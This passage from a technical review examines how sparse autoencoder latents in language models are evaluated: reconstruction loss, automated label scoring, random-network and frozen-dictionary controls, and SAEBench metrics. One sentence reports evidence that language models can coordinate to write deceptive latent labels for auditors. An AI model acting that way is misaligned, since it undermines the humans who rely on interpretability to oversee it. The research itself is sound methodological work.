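|---|---|---|
| Total variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| Variance explained | 0.807 | 0.961 |
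| Rise in loss after splicing | 66% | 76.5% |

The larger model's SAE made nearly four times the squared error of the smaller model's, but the larger model's activations had 18 times the variance, so its SAE explained a larger share of the variance. At all five other sparsity levels, the larger model's SAE also scored better on variance explained, and the smaller model's scored better on loss.

But the evidence about loss is weak. The log covers one SAE per condition, the table's confidence intervals for loss overlap, and the training was short. With ten times as much training and 32 active latents, the larger model's loss rose less than the smaller one's (8% against 10%). The table is therefore better evidence that variance explained shouldn't be compared across models than that larger models are harder to reconstruct.

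### Rebuilding latents from their explanations

Splicing in x̂ tests the latents' numerical values, but a reader of the explanations has only descriptions of the latents. Gao and colleagues devised a harsher test based on the descriptions. They explained each latent in words or patterns simple enough for a program to apply, used the explanation to predict the latent's value at each token, decoded those predictions into an activation and spliced that in. If an explanation misses cases where the latent fires, or predicts firing where there is none, the model's predictions get worse. Unlike ordinary spliced-in loss, this score would get worse if someone shuffled the explanations among the latents.

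Their explanations came from a method called Neuron to Graph. It takes a passage and a token where the latent fires, and finds the shortest run of tokens ending there that still makes the latent fire at half strength or more. It then replaces each token in the run with a blank, one at a time. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard. The explanation is a collection of these patterns, each with a predicted value. Gao and colleagues rescaled the predictions to fit the latent's real values as closely as possible.

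On GPT-2, these rebuilt activations preserved more of the model's performance than an account based only on pairs of adjacent tokens. Wider dictionaries did better, and so did those with fewer active latents. An ordinary splice, by contrast, usually gives better results with more active latents, because they make the copy more accurate. A researcher choosing a sparsity level could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

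English can express descriptions that token patterns can't, such as "the user is angry". But using English descriptions requires a language model to predict the value of every latent at every token. Gao and colleagues already found it extremely expensive to have GPT-4 check how often English explanations give false positives, and they left better explanations for this test to future work.

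## What do automated interpretation scores test?

Unlike spliced-in loss, auto-interpretation scores measure the quality of the labels given to latents. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this kind of score for neurons, using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Researchers have since applied it to millions of SAE latents.

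### From activating text to a score

A researcher runs the language model over a large sample of text and records where each latent fires. A labelling model then receives some of the passages where a latent fired, with the active tokens marked, and summarises what they have in common. The label depends on which passages are chosen. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave the labelling model 40 passages per latent. For one latent of Gemma 2 9B, the passages with the strongest activations led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activations led to a label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy". Predictions of new firings had an accuracy of 0.93 with the second label and 0.74 with the first.

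In the last step, a judge model receives the label and a fresh set of passages. In Bills and colleagues' version, called simulation, the judge predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions s and the real activations a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)² )

The sums run over all tokens of all test passages, and ā and s̄ are averages. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4 and the judge predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0, the score is 0.87, even though the judge missed the last token. Most of GPT-4's labels scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary, but more than 1,000 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8.

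Simulation is expensive, and Paulo and colleagues argued that much of it is unnecessary. An SAE latent is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires. They therefore treated a label as a yes-or-no classifier and introduced two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing. The costs below assume Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 passages per latent. The last column is based on people's ratings of how well 81 labels fitted particular passages.

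| Method | What the judge sees | What the judge predicts | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A passage | The activation at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | A passage | Whether the latent fires anywhere in it | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | A passage with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens fit the label | $676 | 0.69 |

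The three scores can differ widely for the same label. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that fires on words such as "is" in certain sentences, with a label about verbs that link a subject to further information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the marked words were linking verbs, but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance, because it was too vague about which sentences make the latent fire. The label for another latent, which fires on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could recognise a marked link but could not work out which part of it made the latent fire.

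### A latent for greyhounds

Suppose a latent fires only on mentions of greyhounds, and the labelling model labels it "dogs". In a million passages, 1,000 mention a dog, and 50 of those mention a greyhound. A detection test mixes passages on which the latent fires with an equal number of random passages on which it doesn't. The judge marks every greyhound passage as a match. It errs on a random passage only if the passage mentions another kind of dog, as 950 of the 999,950 passages that don't mention a greyhound do. Its expected accuracy is therefore 99.95%.

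If the silent passages all come from texts about poodles and terriers instead, the judge answers yes to those too. Its accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing, even though the latent and the label haven't changed.

Simulation has the same weakness if the test passages are the usual mix of random ones and those with the strongest activations. Bills and colleagues used five of each, and the chance that any of five random passages mentions another breed is about 0.5%. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument with a neuron that fires on "2000" and a label that also covers "2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers but will nearly always get a perfect score.

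Testing on a random sample of text would expose the error, but the sample would have to be enormous because only 1 passage in 20,000 mentions a greyhound. An alternative that needs fewer passages is to choose silent passages that are harder to distinguish from activating ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate another latent with a similar decoder direction, and cite earlier findings that many labels do not distinguish between such neighbours. Delisle and Tan include up to 50 of these passages per latent, alongside 50 random ones. The method works only if the dictionary has a suitable neighbour, such as a latent for poodles.

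### Precision, recall and sensitivity

A label can be too broad or too narrow. Precision is the share of label-matching text that makes the latent fire, and recall is the share of text making the latent fire that matches the label. "Dogs" has a recall of 1 for the greyhound latent, but a precision of only 50/1,000, or 5%. If the latent fired on all dogs and the label were "greyhounds", precision would be 1 and recall would be 5%.

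Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall for 300 of the neurons whose GPT-4 labels had scored at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each label, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday". To test recall, they searched a corpus for strings on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fitted the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50.

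The combined F1 score averaged 0.56 and had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 300 labels had simulation scores above 0.8, and restricting the range of a score nearly always weakens its correlations. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that these labels account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. But counting weak activations can't explain the low precision, since it makes high precision easier to reach.

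Part of the problem is vague wording. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". A label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark, so nobody can be certain whether the label is false.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests the scoring formulas themselves. It starts with a correct description of a unit, written as a list of which inputs contain the concept. One test deletes a random half of the positive entries, which makes the description too narrow. The other adds random positive entries until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound formula should give the damaged description a lower score, and to pass a test it must do so in more than 90% of cases.

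Only five of 18 formulas passed both tests: F1, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and two others that also work well for rare concepts. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on firing and silent inputs, detected the extra labels in only 54% of cases. Correlation detected them in nearly all cases on a uniform sample, but in only 60% when half the sample came from the strongest activations. The greyhound example shows how balanced accuracy can miss extra labels. Over the full million passages, "dogs" has a balanced accuracy of 99.95%, even though its F1 is about 0.10 and its correlation with the latent's firing is about 0.22.

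Adding random labels only crudely imitates a real over-broad concept, but Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results with real superclasses, such as "dogs" for "greyhounds". They also compared the formulas on units with known functions, such as the output units of image classifiers. A formula would score 1 if it ranked every correct pairing of unit and label above every incorrect one. Ordinary correlation scored 0.88, and the version that oversamples strong activations scored 0.66.

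Low precision has two possible causes. The label may be too broad, or the latent may fire on only an arbitrary part of a concept, as when feature absorption stops a "begins with S" latent from firing on "short". *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) isolates the second cause by leaving out the label. The researchers gave 15 passages on which a latent fires to GPT-4.1-mini and had it write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. The greyhound latent would do well on this test whatever its label, because the new passages would also be about greyhounds.

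Of 1,347 latents with auto-interpretation scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. So most high-scoring latents were sensitive, but about 6% were not, despite their high scores. Tian and colleagues checked that flaws in the new passages did not explain this. Human raters, who did not know which passages were which, judged 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

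Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from at least 0.92 with 65,000 latents to at most 0.87 with a million. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that larger SAEs scored higher on detection and fuzzing. A researcher who chose a dictionary by those scores might therefore get latents that fail to fire on more of what their labels describe. The sensitivity figures cover only common latents that still fire on short excerpts, which excludes 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries. When Tian and colleagues gave the writing model the latent's label as well as the examples, the latent was less likely to fire on the new passages, apparently because many labels were too general.

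### Could a judge score well without the label?

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for clues to the right answer in the test passages. Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their labels, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. In a firing passage, the software marks only the fairly strong activations. In a silent passage, it marks random tokens, and their number matches the average count of all active tokens, including weak ones, in a firing passage. On GPT-2, silent passages therefore had 3.6 marks on average, and firing passages had 1.9.

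Chen's rule, which only counts marks and ignores both the label and the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same tests. The rule requires the number of marks in the silent passages, but a version without that information still reached 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

The judges did not seem to be using this clue. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, accuracy changed by only 0.001 for the one original judge that could be retested. Published rankings of SAEs may therefore be sound, but a fuzzing accuracy of 0.84 isn't evidence for a label when a rule that ignores labels does better. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score next to every judge's score, and repeating the test with labels shuffled among latents. One commercial model was clearly using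 the labels. On passages without these clues, its simulated activations correlated with the real ones at 0.331 when it used the real labels and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones.

Shuffling the labels is a good check on the judge, but it doesn't test whether a label is precise. It would replace "dogs" with an unrelated label such as "legal contracts", and "dogs" would easily score higher even if it were imprecise.

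### What a latent responds to and what it does

All these tests compare a label with the text that makes a latent fire, but they do not measure the latent's effect on the model's output. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

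Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether neurons chosen by their labels affect the model's output. In one task, GPT-2 XL completed sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". The researchers took neurons whose labels concerned locations, replaced their activations with those from a sentence about another country, and checked whether the answer changed to match that country. Across most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers did better. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the concept had far more effect, so the model did use neurons that the labels failed to pick out. SAE latents may do better than neurons, since SAEs were designed to separate features that neurons mix.

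Paulo and colleagues devised an intervention score for SAE latents. They amplify a latent while the model continues a prompt, and measure how much more likely a separate scoring model finds the label after reading the amplified continuation instead of a normal one:

S = average of [ ln p(label | amplified text) − ln p(label | normal text) ]

If the probability of the label "Asia" rises from 0.02 to 0.08, the gain in log probability is ln 4, or about 1.39. Latents are compared only at equal strengths of intervention, measured by KL divergence, because a strong enough intervention makes the model produce the same words every time, and those words are easy to describe.

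In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Each latent had two labels, one written from its inputs and graded by fuzzing, the other written from its outputs and graded by intervention. Some latents with poor fuzzing scores had clear effects. For example, one made the model write words about reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple theme. The latents whose inputs were easiest to describe were therefore not the ones whose effects were easiest to describe. The comparison doesn't show how often a label written from inputs is wrong about effects, which would require grading the same label on both tests.

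Labels written from the text that activates a latent often differ from labels written from the vocabulary tokens that its direction favours. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds for 100 latents whose labels had passed tests on both inputs and outputs. Human raters found the two labels similar in 41% of cases. In another 23%, the two together gave a broader description than either alone, and in a further 23%, a more accurate one. The match is probably worse for latents in general, because these labels had already passed the tests.

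*From Input to Output* (2026) keeps the two descriptions separate, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports a connection between them. This format is clearer than a single label because readers can see which description concerns causes and which concerns effects. The rating doesn't establish whether either kind of label helps people steer a model.

### Scoring latents without words

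A latent might have a clear meaning that nobody can put into a short phrase. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore dropped the label and adapted a game from research on word lists, in which the judge sees five passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Human judges were right 65% of the time on 56 latents from a small language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, higher than for any label-based test in the table above. A method that needs less compute, which uses a small text-embedding model to check whether activating passages are similar, had a correlation of 0.48 with the human results.

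The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, and they saw only 10 to 20 puzzles per latent on average. The comparison with the table is also not quite fair, because in the earlier study people rated labels while models predicted firing, but here both did the same task. On Campbell and Fiske's scale, agreement between such similar methods is closer to reliability than to validity. The agreement is good evidence that a language model can replace a human judge on this task.

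Intruder detection does not use a label, so errors in the label cannot affect the score, but the comparisons are still often easy. The intruder comes from passages that activate other latents, so it is usually about a different subject. A passage about steel prices is easy to spot among four about greyhounds, whereas one about poodles would test whether the latent responds to greyhounds in particular or to dogs in general.

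### When the labelling model and the judge share errors

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *DECODE* that language models both write the labels and grade them, with little human oversight. Using several labelling models only partly solves this, since they may agree because they share biases. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels, which would matter if an auditor relied on models that might be misaligned.

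The test compares the judge's predictions with the latent's real activity, so if the labelling model and the judge share a false belief about a latent, the predictions will usually fail. The greyhound label still scores highly because the test passages are too easy, and an independent judge would give it the same score. Shared habits of language are a more serious problem. Suppose a labelling model writes "formal tone" for a latent that fires on legal documents, and the judge also associates the phrase mainly with such documents. The judge will predict the firing correctly, but a person who reads the label will expect the latent to fire on wedding invitations too. Delisle and Tan had two models from different companies grade each other's labels, which reduces this risk but does not remove it if both models learned the habit from similar text.

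The evaluation does become circular when the judge compares one label with another instead of with the latent. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to produce labels and has a judge decide whether each one matches an existing reference label. The instructions tell the judge to count a broader or narrower concept as a match, so "dogs" would pass if the reference were "greyhounds". The comparison also wouldn't reveal whether the reference label itself was false.

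Simple mistakes by the judge may be less of a worry than they used to be. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a method for training SAEs, reports that GPT-5-mini's judgements matched people's 97.3% of the time. GPT-5-mini's scores for latents also correlated with those from the larger GPT-5, at 0.81 to 0.94. This suggests that current models apply labels much as people do, but the usual test passages would also mislead a person applying the label "dogs".

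### The construct that the score fits

An auto-interpretation score measures how well a particular judge can predict, from a short label, when a latent fires on a particular set of passages. Changing either the judge or the passages changes the score. With the same labels, Paulo and colleagues got a median fuzzing accuracy of 0.70 from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.76 from the 70B model. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of text, sample, labelling model and wording together changed scores more than the SAE's design did.

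Predictability is worth measuring because someone searching a million latents needs labels that indicate roughly which text activates each one, and a label with a high score usually does that. But predictability only describes how a latent's activations relate to text. A latent can be predictable without affecting the network's output. Latents can even be predictable in a network with random weights, which has no learned computation to explain.

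A low score is harder to interpret because the problem may lie in the latent or in the label. Kim and colleagues built a tool that helps people tell which. It shows labels from three models alongside the results of three tests, and an expert sorts the latents into categories. If the activating passages have nothing in common, the latent is noisy and a better label won't help. If they share a word ending or a topic that the labels omit, a new label may be enough. Experts sorted a small number of latents by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest of a 16,384-latent dictionary. Nobody knows the right answers for those latents either, so the categories depend on how the experts read the passages.

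## Do the scores drop when there is nothing learned to find?

A score that measures what a model has learned should fall when researchers apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing. This test of discriminant validity is easy to run because anyone can make a network with random weights. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tried it on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. Some maps still looked plausible after they randomised the classifier's weights.

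*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) names such results after a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown. The usual analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were positive by chance. A statistical correction removes that error, but many cases in interpretability are harder because an effect can be far above chance and still be no larger than in a random network.

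### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs with 32 active latents on the residual stream at several layers. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- Fully re-randomised: random numbers replace every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. This includes the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.
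- Re-randomised except for embeddings: the input embeddings and the matrix that produces the output keep their trained values.
- Step 0: the model has the weights it started with before training.
- Noise control: the model keeps its trained weights, but every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector as its embedding, so the model never sees the same word as the same vector twice.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE and then acted as the judge in the fuzzing test. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained model and the three random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. On variance explained, too, the random networks were broadly closer to the trained model than the noise control was.

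The match between trained and random networks was weaker in small models. Label scores for random versions of Pythia-70M were relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on a one-layer transformer had found a clear difference between trained and random weights. They also found that re-randomised networks resembled the trained ones more closely than step-0 networks did. They suspect this is because re-randomising preserves the overall size of the weights. A researcher who used only step 0 as a control might therefore think a score separates trained from random networks better than it does.

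Loss recovered cannot be tested on a random network. Such a network predicts text very badly whether it receives the real activations or the reconstructions, so a reconstruction has no useful performance to preserve.

The findings held when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size and, for some models, used ten times as much training text. One variation also showed that label scores can miss differences in reconstruction quality. On Pythia-1B, they trained a very small SAE with only twice as many latents as activation dimensions and four latents active at a time. It explained clearly less variance and recovered less loss than the standard SAE, but its label scores were similar.

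### Single words and abstract concepts

Heap and colleagues expected the latents of trained and random networks to differ in kind, even where the scores were alike. They measured this by how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the latent's total activation across its strongest passages that falls on token t. The entropy H is 0 for a latent that fires only on "papers" and ln 4, or about 1.39, for one whose activation is spread evenly over four tokens.

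In trained models, entropy rose from early layers to late ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it stayed low at every depth. The latents in the random versions of Pythia-6.9B included ones for "papers", "trainers", "small" and "tasks", some of them more than halfway through the network.

Entropy is useful alongside a label score but not in place of one, because high entropy doesn't always indicate abstraction. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents fired on unrelated words. In random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse label scores, whereas the trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their labels. An average label score hides this difference because a latent for one word can score as well as a latent for an abstract concept. Low entropy isn't a fault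 in itself, since a model may have a feature for a single word.

### Why a random network has readable latents

A random network still transforms a given word the same way each time it appears. If e is the embedding of "papers", a random weight matrix W always maps it to We. An SAE can assign a latent to the direction of We, and "the word 'papers'" will then be an accurate label for that latent.

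The argument extends to activations that combine many features. Suppose the input is a sparse sum x = Dz + ε, where z lists the strengths of the features, D contains their directions and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the output is also a sparse sum of the same features. This calculation omits the nonlinear steps in real layers. Heap and colleagues therefore passed three sparse features, packed into two dimensions, through a small random network with a ReLU. The output still looked like three sparse features, and if anything they were easier to separate.

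Random networks may also create apparent sparsity. When Heap and colleagues fed Gaussian noise to a random network, SAEs needed nearly as few active latents to reconstruct its output as they did for output from truly sparse data. The paper leaves open which effect matters more in transformers. For label scores, preservation seems to matter more, because in the noise control a network with trained weights scored near chance when words had no stable embeddings.

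Labels for a random network's latents can therefore be true. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might faithfully describe the simple computation such a network performs, which includes passing on the identity of each word. In Messick's terms, a high score may be valid when interpreted as evidence that the labels are true, but it is a mistake to interpret it as evidence that the latents reflect something the model learned.

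This may also explain an earlier result that Heap and colleagues cite, in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure from trained chess models much better than from random ones. In language, a rare concept often has its own rare word, such as "serendipitous", but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or have its own token.

### A benchmark on which trained models did better

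Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with SAEBench, using SAEs for the trained and randomly initialised versions of Pythia-1B. The SAEs for the trained model generally scored significantly higher on the benchmark's metrics. The exception was targeted probe perturbation, which removes the latents most relevant to one class of text and checks whether this worsens a classifier for that class but not classifiers for other classes.

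This result is compatible with Heap and colleagues' findings. Several parts of SAEBench test for concepts chosen in advance, such as a person's profession, and an SAE is unlikely to isolate a concept that the network does not represent well. Fuzzing does not depend on preselected concepts, because the labelling model can describe whatever the latent detects. The random model in this comparison was also initialised rather than re-randomised, and Heap and colleagues found that initialised models resemble trained models less than re-randomised models do.

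Karvonen and colleagues advise caution in comparing scores between models because they designed most of the metrics to compare SAEs for the same model. Classifiers trained on the random model's activations were much less accurate before any latents were removed, so removing latents could not lower their accuracy as much. A different starting point can therefore raise or lower one model's score relative to another's.

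### Random dictionaries for a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the SAE. This tests whether a good score depends on what the SAE has learned. They built three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: each latent has a random direction that never changes. The encoder, which determines when latents fire, trains as usual.
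- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what each latent responds to. Training sets only the threshold for firing and the decoder's directions.

The soft-frozen baseline came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the steps, one SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most of its directions had barely moved.

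The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. At an L0 of 160, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE, in which each latent has a learned threshold, explained 0.85 of the variance, and its soft-frozen version explained 0.79. The table gives results at the same sparsity for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latent values across a whole batch of tokens. Probing tests how well the single most relevant latent predicts a concept, with chance at 0.50. Causal editing is the RAVEL test.

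| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder's variance explained rose to 0.57 when Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions mostly from those along which real activations vary. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 on auto-interpretation, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Some of the baselines' latents had quite abstract labels, such as words that express kindness.

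Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second claim is well supported, but "match" is too strong for their full table of results. Across three layers of two models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a frozen version. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each test used only three seeds, so some of the non-significant gaps may be real.

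The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Practically no latent can point exactly at a feature, since Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but training can still turn latents partly towards features. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a free component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If training turns that component towards a feature, the latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for two typical unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Soft-frozen latents could therefore contain a good deal of learned information, and causal editing does get worse as the constraint tightens.

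The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for label scores, because these scores depend on when a latent fires. The encoder determines that, and both decoder baselines leave it free to learn. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues had found something similar with an untrained SAE, whose median scores on Gemma 2 9B were 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained SAE and 0.51 for random labels. So label scores fall when firing is random, but they stay high when the latents' directions are mostly random. The high scores with random directions are a problem for anyone who uses a well-labelled latent's direction as the model's own representation of the concept.

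Probing scores held up better than label scores under random firing because the language model itself has learned about sentiment and professions, and a random projection of its activations retains some of that information. A test that picks the best of 73,728 random projections for each concept will often find a fairly good one. With five latents instead of one, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.85 and the best baseline 0.80.

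RAVEL has a different weakness because its score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone. An edit that changed nothing would get 0 for the first and 1 for the second, averaging 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.56 is poor. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen JumpReLU dictionary explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.49 on causal editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained SAE. We can learn very little about either dictionary by comparing their scores at that layer.

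Paulo and colleagues' intervention test, which scores labels describing the effects of amplifying a latent, separated trained latents from random ones more clearly. Trained latents scored higher, especially under stronger interventions, and random latents had no interpretable effects even in late layers, where trained latents scored best. This is evidence that trained directions affect the output in ways that random ones do not. But the random latents came from a wholly untrained SAE, which also fails ordinary label tests, so the intervention test might not separate a trained SAE from a soft-frozen one.

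### High variance explained with few true features

Nobody knows what the right features are in a real model, so the baselines for real models cannot show whether the trained SAE found them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a high enough cosine similarity with it.

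When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost only the most common features. In this test, the most common 9% of features accounted for about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features. A feature that is active only when a model considers deceiving someone would probably be rare.

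Feature frequency only partly explains the poor recovery. When every feature was equally common, the same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the true feature for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible.

These percentages may not carry over to language models. The artificial activations have one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas an L0 of 160 in Gemma-2-2B is one for every 14, so features in the artificial data interfere with each other more. But the artificial features occur independently, and the correlations in real data can make recovery harder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simple setting, because frozen TopK SAEs also remained competitive on Gemma. That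 inference is weak because it relies on scores that their own paper shows are poor evidence of recovery.

### Reporting the gap

A random control is most informative when researchers report it beside every score, because a change in method can raise both. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of translating a model's internal vectors into lists of words. The older method is the logit lens, and the tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. The score measures how similar the words in each list are in meaning. For one set of weights in a small Pythia model, the tuned lens raised the score from 0.116 to 0.167, an apparent improvement of 43%. But the score for randomised weights also rose, from 0.070 to 0.116, so the gap between real and random weights grew only from 0.047 to 0.051, or about 9%.

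*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes turning such comparisons into formal hypothesis tests. For example, a researcher could score 19 randomised networks alongside the trained one. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all. The paper calls passing such a test a low bar, and recommends several kinds of control because each tests something different. For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines on the same data, scoring them on every metric used to argue that the SAE has learned meaningful features, repeating with several seeds where possible, and interpreting the gap on each metric separately.

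| Control | What stays the same | What a clear gap supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The latents and the test passages | The judge is using the labels |
| Frozen or untrained SAE | The trained language model | Training the randomised part of the SAE improved the score |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | The text, the architecture and what the embeddings contain | The score depends on what the layers learned |
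| Fully random model | The text and the architecture | The score depends on something the model learned |
| Partly trained model | The text, the architecture and early learning | The score depends on what the model learned later |

Without a control, a fuzzing score of 0.9 shows only that the labels predict when the latents fire, and a variance explained of 0.85 shows only that the reconstruction is close. Neither is evidence that the latents correspond to anything the model learned, because random networks and partly random dictionaries can score nearly as high on both.

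If a control scores equally well, the score does not support the claim that the control was meant to test, but the claim may still be true. The metric may miss a difference that a better one would detect, as token entropy partly did for trained and random Pythia models. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both say that their results count against the evaluations but do not show that SAEs learn nothing.

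A large gap between the scores for trained and random networks is evidence that training affects the score. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the networks differ in everything the trained one has learned. The trained network's activations could contain clearer information about a concept, and so give the SAE a more readable latent, even if the later layers never use that latent's direction.

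## Do the scores agree with each other and with known answers?

Testing a score on random networks can show whether it responds to learning, but researchers mostly use scores to choose between trained SAEs, which requires finer distinctions. A score suits that purpose if repeated measurements give the same ranking, other scores support that ranking, and the top-ranked SAE comes closest to the truth in cases where the truth is known.

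### Eight metrics and 200 SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench in 2025 to compare SAEs on eight metrics instead of on reconstruction and sparsity alone.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction, with zeroed activations as the baseline |
| Auto-interpretation | How well a judge predicts from a label which passages make a latent fire |
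| Sparse probing | How well the one to five most relevant latents predict a concept chosen in advance |
| Feature absorption | How often the latents for a first letter fail on a word while other latents take over |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact about a city and leaves its other facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
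| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing the latents for gender stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

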